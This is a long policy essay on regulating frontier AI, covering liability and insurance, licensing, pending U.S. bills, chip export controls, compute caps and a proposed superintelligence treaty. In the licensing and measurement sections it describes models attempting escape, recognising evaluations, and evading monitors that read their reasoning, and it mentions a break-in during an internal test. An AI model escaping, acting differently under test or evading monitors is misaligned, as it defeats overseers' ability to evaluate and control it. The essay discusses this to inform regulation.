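The developer bears only $50 million, or 5%, of the $1 billion in expected harm it creates. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $800 million better off but the developer $150 million worse off. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this incentive problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The developer's real expected payment would be below $50 million, because some victims would fail to prove their case.

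The largest developers are worth many times $50 billion, so the threat of liability gives them a stronger incentive than smaller developers have to prevent a disaster that large. But that threat does not add an incentive for any developer, however wealthy, to prevent a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue.

Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. The table shows the same developer with different amounts of cover, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

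| Insurance | Most that victims could recover | Developer's expected cost, including premium | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $100 billion | $150 billion | $150 million | 15% |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 100% |

Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the developer and charge less for better safeguards. But no private insurer could offer the third option. Insured losses from natural disasters worldwide came to about $140 billion in 2024. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. If they charged careful and careless developers the same, the premium would raise costs without improving safety.

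The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each reactor operator must buy about $500 million in private insurance. After a serious accident, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund, for a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator an interest in its rivals' safety, which would suit an industry in which one company's accident could hurt every other company. But the act also caps the operators' liability, so it is better at compensating victims of a moderate accident than at deterring a very large one.

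Scholars have proposed two main ways around the limit. Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts should apply strict liability and add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of something far worse. Suppose the flaw in the example also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident. The developer currently avoids paying for $950 million of the expected harm. An extra $9.5 billion in damages after the small accident would cover that gap, because 0.1 × $9.5 billion = $950 million, and a company worth $50 billion could pay it.

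The idea is clever because it makes the developer pay before a catastrophe, while a court can still collect the money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, and a tenfold error would change the award by billions of dollars. The award would also face a constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damage would be lawful. If the small accident cost $100 million, Weil's award would be 95 times that. A statute that set the formula in advance might survive a constitutional challenge better than a jury's decision, but no court has tested one.

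*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to buy its cover, at fees based on experts' estimates of each developer's risk. Because they would pay before any accident, they could not escape the fee by going bankrupt afterward. The estimates are the proposal's weak point, because experts' figures for catastrophic risk differ enormously and each developer would lobby for a low one.

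Legislators have been less ambitious. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill would help a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot, but it wouldn't change the figures in the example because it doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

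The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate update to the EU's product liability rules applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes developers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, and has similar rules on evidence. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other national laws.

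Military uses of AI may need their own liability rule. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that legal protections written for conventional weapons could shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the danger.

Liability would be more useful alongside audits. A developer that ignored a verifier's recommendation would struggle to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the developer to hand them over. Ignoring a recommendation could therefore cost the developer a lot of money in a later lawsuit, even if Commerce had no power to enforce it.

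## Should developers need permission to train or release a model?

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer train and release a model unless officials stopped it, whereas licensing would require the developer to get government approval first. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency with this power. Congress has not created one, and at least two of the bills that would make developers submit models for government testing would let the developers ignore the results.

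### How a licence works

Suppose a statute required a licence to release any model above 10^26 FLOP. The developer of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Application.** The developer tells the agency what the model is, who will use it and how.
2. **Evidence.** It submits a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for that use, backed by test results and security plans.
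3. **Review.** Officials check the argument, run their own tests and ask for whatever is missing.
4. **Decision.** The agency grants the licence, usually with conditions. It might allow access through the company's servers but forbid publishing the weights.
5. **Refusal.** If the evidence falls short, the agency gives written reasons, and the developer can fix the problem and apply again.
6. **Appeal.** The developer can ask a more senior official to reconsider, then go to court.

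A statute that requires permission must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, an understaffed agency can stop a release by doing nothing, but if it counts as approval, a developer can get permission by submitting more material than officials have time to read.

Model updates also make licensing difficult. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of approval rules, cites an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects too. A small update could therefore invalidate the tests behind a licence, but requiring a new application for every update would overwhelm the agency.

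### Training, internal use and release

A government could require permission at three points.

| Permission to | What officials can examine | Risks it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Planned compute, security and earlier models | Theft or escape during training; building a model that nobody can control | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Use internally | The finished model, before staff rely on it | Escape from the company's network; sabotage of its research; misuse by staff | Harm during training |
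| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers; publication of dangerous weights | Anything that happens before release |

A release licence would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. A licence for internal use could have included conditions on that test, such as running it on a network with no internet connection. But the agency couldn't forbid all internal use until it had approved the model, because the developer has to run the model to produce the evidence needed for approval.

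Nuclear plants offer a precedent for separate permissions, since a company traditionally needs one permit to build a reactor and another licence to operate it. Mark and Scher would require approval for training, for publishing weights and for giving customers access. Their list leaves out internal use, which is a serious gap if developers don't release their strongest models.

### What the federal proposals would stop

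The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the firmest-sounding ban: nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

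But the act doesn't require a model to pass the tests. The department would report the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, and a developer that had cooperated could then release the model anyway. A developer could also release its model if the department requested nothing, because it only has to hand over what it's asked for. Slow testing might stop a release, though, because the act doesn't define "participate" and the department could argue that a developer hasn't participated until the tests are finished. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the act provides no new funding, so slow tests are quite likely.

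A developer must take part once it takes steps to start a training run, but officials couldn't stop the run. The deployment ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it doesn't apply to internal use. On licensing, the act only requires the department to send Congress recommendations within 360 days.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights, and the software to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would respond with guidance that the developer wouldn't have to follow. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It adds that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs longer than 21 days. Presumably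 the developer could still release the model.

The penalty clause in that bill is odd because the size of the fine would depend partly on the NSA. A developer that skipped the access period would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance, so the fine would keep growing until the NSA issued some. A developer that followed the rule would owe nothing even if the guidance never came. A developer that broke it could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and handing it over within seven days of a warning.

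Warner and Schatz's AI Safety Board bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would require access 45 days before release. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz objected. Any one senator can block such a request, so the objection is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted.

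A 45-day access period gives officials more time to test, but it is a licence only if the board can extend it or refuse the release. It is unclear whether silence, delay or a bad test result would extend the period or block the release. The fines are also small for the largest companies. The proposed daily maximum for a violation is $250,000, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue brings in about every seven minutes.

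Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that developers would have to give the NSA full access to a model before release, so that the agency could test whether it helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes the review as mandatory but mentions no deadline, pass mark or power to refuse, so it may be another checkpoint.

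Cruz himself was negotiating a draft bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also owe a duty of care, much as under SB 1047, to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

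As described, the power would be a veto rather than a licence, because officials would have to act to block a model. They could stop a release after a bad result, but their silence or delay probably wouldn't stop one. The negotiators had not settled how far the power would extend and had published no text.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described this draft as the most likely route to a federal law in 2026. But on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election.

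### What could a regulator measure?

Supporters of licensing often point to drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. Regulators in those industries can measure a lot before they approve anything. A drug company gives its product to hundreds or thousands of people and compares their results with those of people given a placebo or an existing treatment. An aircraft manufacturer shows that the wing can carry 150% of the greatest load expected in service, and that catastrophic failures should happen less than about once per billion flight hours. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a damaged reactor core from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves.

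AI developers have nothing as good. Suppose a model makes no attempt to escape in 10,000 independent tests. A standard statistical rule puts the true rate, with 95% confidence, below about

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%.

If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the result is still consistent with up to 300 escape attempts a day. That upper limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

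The assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in use is getting weaker. Aircraft regulators don't have this problem, because a wing can't recognise a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute replayed its Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. It is unclear from the institute's figures alone whether those models are safer or just better at recognising a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

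Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Testers who get a model to write working attack code have proved that it can, but if they fail, more skilled testers might succeed a week later. An agency that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse nearly every advanced model or accept weak evidence.

Some safeguards are much easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a test network connects to the internet, how many employees can copy the weights, and whether anyone could alter the activity logs. Mark and Scher compare such measures to the accident-prevention features that nuclear regulators require. A first licensing law would work best if it made these safeguards the conditions for approval and used tests of the model mainly as grounds for refusal.

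The older regulators also learned from accidents what to measure. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Even with decades of experience, the FAA left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's staff before approving the plane, and two later crashes killed 346 people.

### The need for Congress

A president probably couldn't set up a licensing system without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question. They also think the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose the reporting duty, is a poor fit, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep software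 off the market.

An agency with the necessary legal authority would still have to write rules. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft. The public then usually gets up to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. That adds up to about eight months, not counting the time to write the rules. Complex rules can need a 180-day comment period, which would bring the total to nearly a year.

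Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from some of these steps. The agency would still have to explain its criteria and apply them consistently, or a court could strike them down as arbitrary. That is difficult when the science of testing changes every few months.

### Are code and weights speech?

The First Amendment could limit a licensing law, depending on what the law covers. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that his source code, which people can read, was expression. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

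Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, because people don't read weights to learn what someone thinks. People do use a model's outputs to express themselves, and others have a right to read those outputs, so a developer could argue that blocking the model also blocks that speech.

If a court accepted that argument, a licence would be a prior restraint, which is a government restriction on speech before it happens. Courts nearly always reject outright bans on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

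Licensing has better prospects in court than a ban. Courts can accept a permit system for speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Licensing systems usually require the applicant to prove safety. Under these conditions, the agency would instead have to show that the model was dangerous, and it couldn't block a release indefinitely by failing to decide.

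What a model is tested for also matters, because courts are more lenient towards rules that ignore the content of speech. A test of whether a model copies itself to another computer is mostly about conduct. But a test of whether it writes instructions for a biological weapon is about content, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule to require one.

Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful negotiation. The Court did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher concede that some courts may find loss of control too abstract. A licence that depended on a model's political views would be much harder to defend.

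The constitutional risk of requiring permission grows as a model moves from training to release, because training consists mostly of running machines, while publishing weights looks the most like speech. Officials know the most about a model just before release, so they would be best able to judge it when a court is most likely to object to the requirement.

### Delay, capture and political abuse

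Fear of delay led Trump to withdraw his stricter order in May 2026. Even Mark and Scher, who call approval rules a sound policy, expect slow rulemaking to be the main obstacle. Delay can also make people less safe, because a model waiting for approval can't help a hospital find flaws in its software. A fixed 45-day review seems tolerable next to the months developers spend planning and training a model. The developer could also keep using the model internally during the review, unless internal use needed permission too.

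Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in 2023 that licensing would crush innovation and that some large companies were promoting fear of AI to avoid competing with open-source models. A high compute threshold would spare most start-ups, but the Hawley and Blumenthal bill also covers anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" a model above the threshold. A small company that adapted a large open model could therefore have to join a federal testing programme before selling its version. Congress could exempt small firms, but some dangerous modifications would then go untested.

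Incumbents can also influence the regulator directly. Warner's July bill would put experts from AI companies on the board that designs the tests, although they couldn't vote on matters that directly benefit their employers. This is hard to avoid while so many of the experts work for the companies.

The danger of political abuse is more serious after the June export order. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable federal oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner's proposed remedy is a statute that would give the federal government more access to models. A statute would make favouritism easier to challenge but wouldn't remove it. An official could still refuse a licence for a bad reason, and the company might lose months of sales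 before a court ruled in its favour.

### Foreign rivals and open models

Trump and other opponents of mandatory review also worry that it would help China. That objection is weakest against a release licence, which could apply equally to a Chinese model sold in the United States. It is much stronger against permission to train, because an American agency can't block a training run in China, and American developers might move their runs abroad.

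Open models are the hardest to control after release. Warner's July bill lets a developer avoid a fine by withdrawing its model, but withdrawal would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights. A licensing requirement would let officials act before publication. It is less essential for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because an emergency order could still work after release.

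Licensing would add the most protection when an American developer wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model. The First Amendment argument against licensing is also strongest in that case. And if a Chinese company published an equally capable model, denying the license would restrict the American developer without preventing anyone from obtaining the capability.

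## Could the law limit computing power or forbid some systems?

Some proposals would limit the computing power available for training instead of judging each model, or would forbid the most advanced systems. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can identify dangers in a finished model. The main limits in force are American export controls aimed at China, and no government is known to cap how much computing power its own developers may use.

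### The export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department agency behind the June letter to Anthropic, relaxed its licensing policy. BIS previously presumed it would deny applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200, but it now reviews them case by case if exporters meet strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

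Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence for chips meant for any company headquartered in China, even if that company operates elsewhere. The guidance was less clear about chips that a Malaysian company, for example, owned and rented to Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November covers such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

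"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about ten months to train a model with 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years for 10^26. Chinese customers can therefore rent enough for small services and experiments, but not enough at one site to keep up with frontier developers. The rule counts connected sites together, so operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among them.

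The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is American and the exporter reports the sale.

The rule slows Chinese developers and the foreign data centres that serve them, but it does not limit American developers, who may train as large a model as they can afford. It also abolished an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Five months before abolishing that classification, Commerce had used more general powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

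### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon add stricter limits by statute. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) identifies three chip bills inside it:

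- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act is meant to combat smuggling, and the defence bill would make businesses track their chips.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The 18-month ban might leave January's policy on the H200 in place because that chip is older than Blackwell. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The November rule already does much of this, but Commerce can withdraw that rule unless Congress makes the requirement law.

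None of these provisions was law as of 9 December. Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025. The new provisions gained support after legislators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. They would not restrict American training runs either.

### Checking customers and registering training runs

To limit computing power at home, a government has to know who is using it. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A "know your customer" rule, borrowed from banking, would make them verify the identity of large customers and report very large computing jobs. Biden's Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but never finalised it. California's SB 1047, which had a similar clause, did not become law.

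Customer checks would miss developers that own their data centres and some customers who divide their work among cloud companies. If a developer split the example model's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly among four companies, each would see only 3 × 10^25, below a reporting threshold of 10^26. Officials would have to combine the companies' reports to notice the total. Splitting a single training run this way would be slow, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but tasks such as generating synthetic training data are easy to split.

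Registration would require the developer to tell officials, before a large training run, how much computation it planned to use, where, and with what security. The EU's notification duty already requires part of this. A cap would hardly be workable without a register, and because a register costs little, even opponents of a cap could reasonably accept one.

### How quickly a cap would wear out

A legal cap would forbid any training run above a fixed total, such as 10^26 FLOP. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so the best model allowed under the cap would improve every year. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years 10^26 FLOP achieves what used to take

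10^26 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. Each entry is the computation that would have been needed in the year the cap began to match a later run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^27 |
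| 10 times | 10^27 | 10^28 | 10^30 |

Tripling is close to the best-known historical estimate. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The data end before AI models were doing much of the laboratories' research, and they leave out gains from training after the main run, so the rate in 2026 could be well above three times a year.

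A cap on computing power might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past progress depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor in larger training runs. Developers kept below the cap would miss any gains that appear only above it.

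Legislators could also lower the cap each year. If efficiency tripled annually, they would have to cut a cap of 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years to hold capability steady. The lower cap would affect many more companies, including some that had never trained a frontier model.

A cap on single training runs becomes less effective as training gets more efficient, so some proposals target the research behind those efficiency gains. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours limiting the total computation that companies use for AI research and development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. The group's forecasting model predicts that this waiting period would delay the full automation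 of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The forecast assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieved

Anthropic recently chose to delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an announcement by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

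In the AI Futures Project's model, the median effect is a delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low largely because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and in the meantime they could use chips set aside for the training run for experiments.

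The estimate for Anthropic is a poor guide to the effect of a delay that applied to everyone, because when only one company waits, another can get there first. If company A is three weeks ahead of company B and waits six weeks, B reaches the dangerous capability first and the world gains only three weeks. If both have to wait six weeks, the world gains six. A universal delay could still gain less time than hoped if it covered only the main training run, since every company's research would continue. A law that also stopped the research would be a much stronger measure, and its effect can't be predicted simply by scaling up the estimate for Anthropic.

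### A moratorium on large data centres

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. His concerns included jobs and the power of the technology's owners, while local opponents often worry more about electricity bills and water. A moratorium would also restrict frontier training, at least eventually. With cooling, 100,000 H100 chips draw roughly 150 megawatts, so a ban on new sites above 100 megawatts would stop a developer from building a new cluster of that size at a single site.

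A ban on new large data centres would be easy to enforce, because a building that uses as much electricity as a small city is hard to hide. But it is a crude way to prevent dangerous training. Companies could keep training frontier models in existing data centres and replace the old chips there with faster ones. The ban would also block sites meant for hospital records or ordinary web services, unless the law exempted them and inspectors checked how the chips were used. It would also make existing data centres more valuable, which would help the companies that already have the most computing power.

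### The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, called for a legal prohibition based on what a system can do. It would apply to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted governments to keep it in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

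More than 800 people had signed the statement when it was released, and the total later passed 100,000. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and people who rarely agree about politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

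The poll is decent evidence that Americans are uneasy, but weak evidence that they support a particular law. An advocacy group commissioned it, the 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, and respondents did not have to weigh a ban against its drawbacks. The two conditions are also hard to write into a statute. Someone would have to decide which scientists count towards a consensus and how to measure public support, perhaps by a vote of the legislature.

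The larger problem is that nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists. A ban would have to restrict something measurable instead, such as training computation, and would then have all the problems of a compute cap.

### The most detailed treaty draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out what such a prohibition might look like between countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and people could go on using existing AI applications that are safe. The main provisions are these:

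1. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and accept monitoring.
2. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could verify how its owners used it. Members would also monitor chip factories, so that new chips could not disappear.
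3. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected secret site, drawing on members' intelligence and on whistleblowers.
4. Members would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
5. Each country would punish offenders under its own law. Against a country that persisted with dangerous development, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force against its AI hardware.

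The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of the example model's 1.2 × 10^26. It fits the limit on chips well, because 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but four years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could not do much harm quickly. But a secret cluster of 160 chips could reach 10^24 in about five months and would fit in a single room, so inspectors would have to find sites much smaller than a frontier data centre.

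The ban on research is meant to keep gains in algorithmic efficiency from undermining the limit on computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could after four years achieve what would have taken 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, and the limit would have lost most of its effect. But the ban is also the provision most likely to fail in an American court. Scher's own legal analysis with Mark concluded that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms.

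Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The US and China have taken only small steps. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mentions a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down".

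The 1987 missile treaty between the US and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent in one way, since each side posted inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory for 13 years. But missiles have few peaceful uses, whereas the same chip can be used for a permitted chatbot and a forbidden training run on the same day. Inspectors of an AI treaty would therefore have to verify what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The US also withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

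### Would a prohibition work, and what would it cost?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He would slow development instead, and has said that government should be able to block dangerous training and internal use as well as releases.

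Lifland disagrees mainly about time. He expects that learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, while Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If both are right, the US would lose its lead long before an American ban had lasted long enough to solve the problem. Lifland therefore wants the US to pause research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. The plan is coherent, but it depends on China seeing a pause as a sign of good faith rather than a chance to catch up.

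Export controls offer some evidence on enforcement. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so governments can start counting chips there. Yet American prosecutors allege that a Singapore company diverted Nvidia technology to China despite the controls. Such diversion matters less for export controls, which can succeed by slowing a rival down, than for a ban on a system that could cause a global catastrophe, which might fail if one secret project succeeded. Supporters of a ban can reply that a secret project would be smaller and slower than projects in an open race, and that inspectors would have more time to find it.

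The loss of benefits is harder to weigh, but it can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a five-year prohibition would result in 30 million deaths that could have been prevented, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the prohibition would be worth it if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The death estimate is probably too high for the first years, because new medicines take time to test and existing models would remain available. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a prohibition would reduce the risk of extinction, and a badly enforced one might increase it by leaving the most reckless developers in the lead.

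A prohibition could also concentrate power. Officials who knew where every large cluster was could use that information against political opponents, and a government that exempted its own military could end up with the only frontier models. Supporters reply that the current race already concentrates power in a handful of companies, and that a cap restricts those companies most. That reply works for a cap that also binds governments and lets outsiders inspect their data centres, but not for one with a secret military exemption, which would also give other countries a good reason to cheat.
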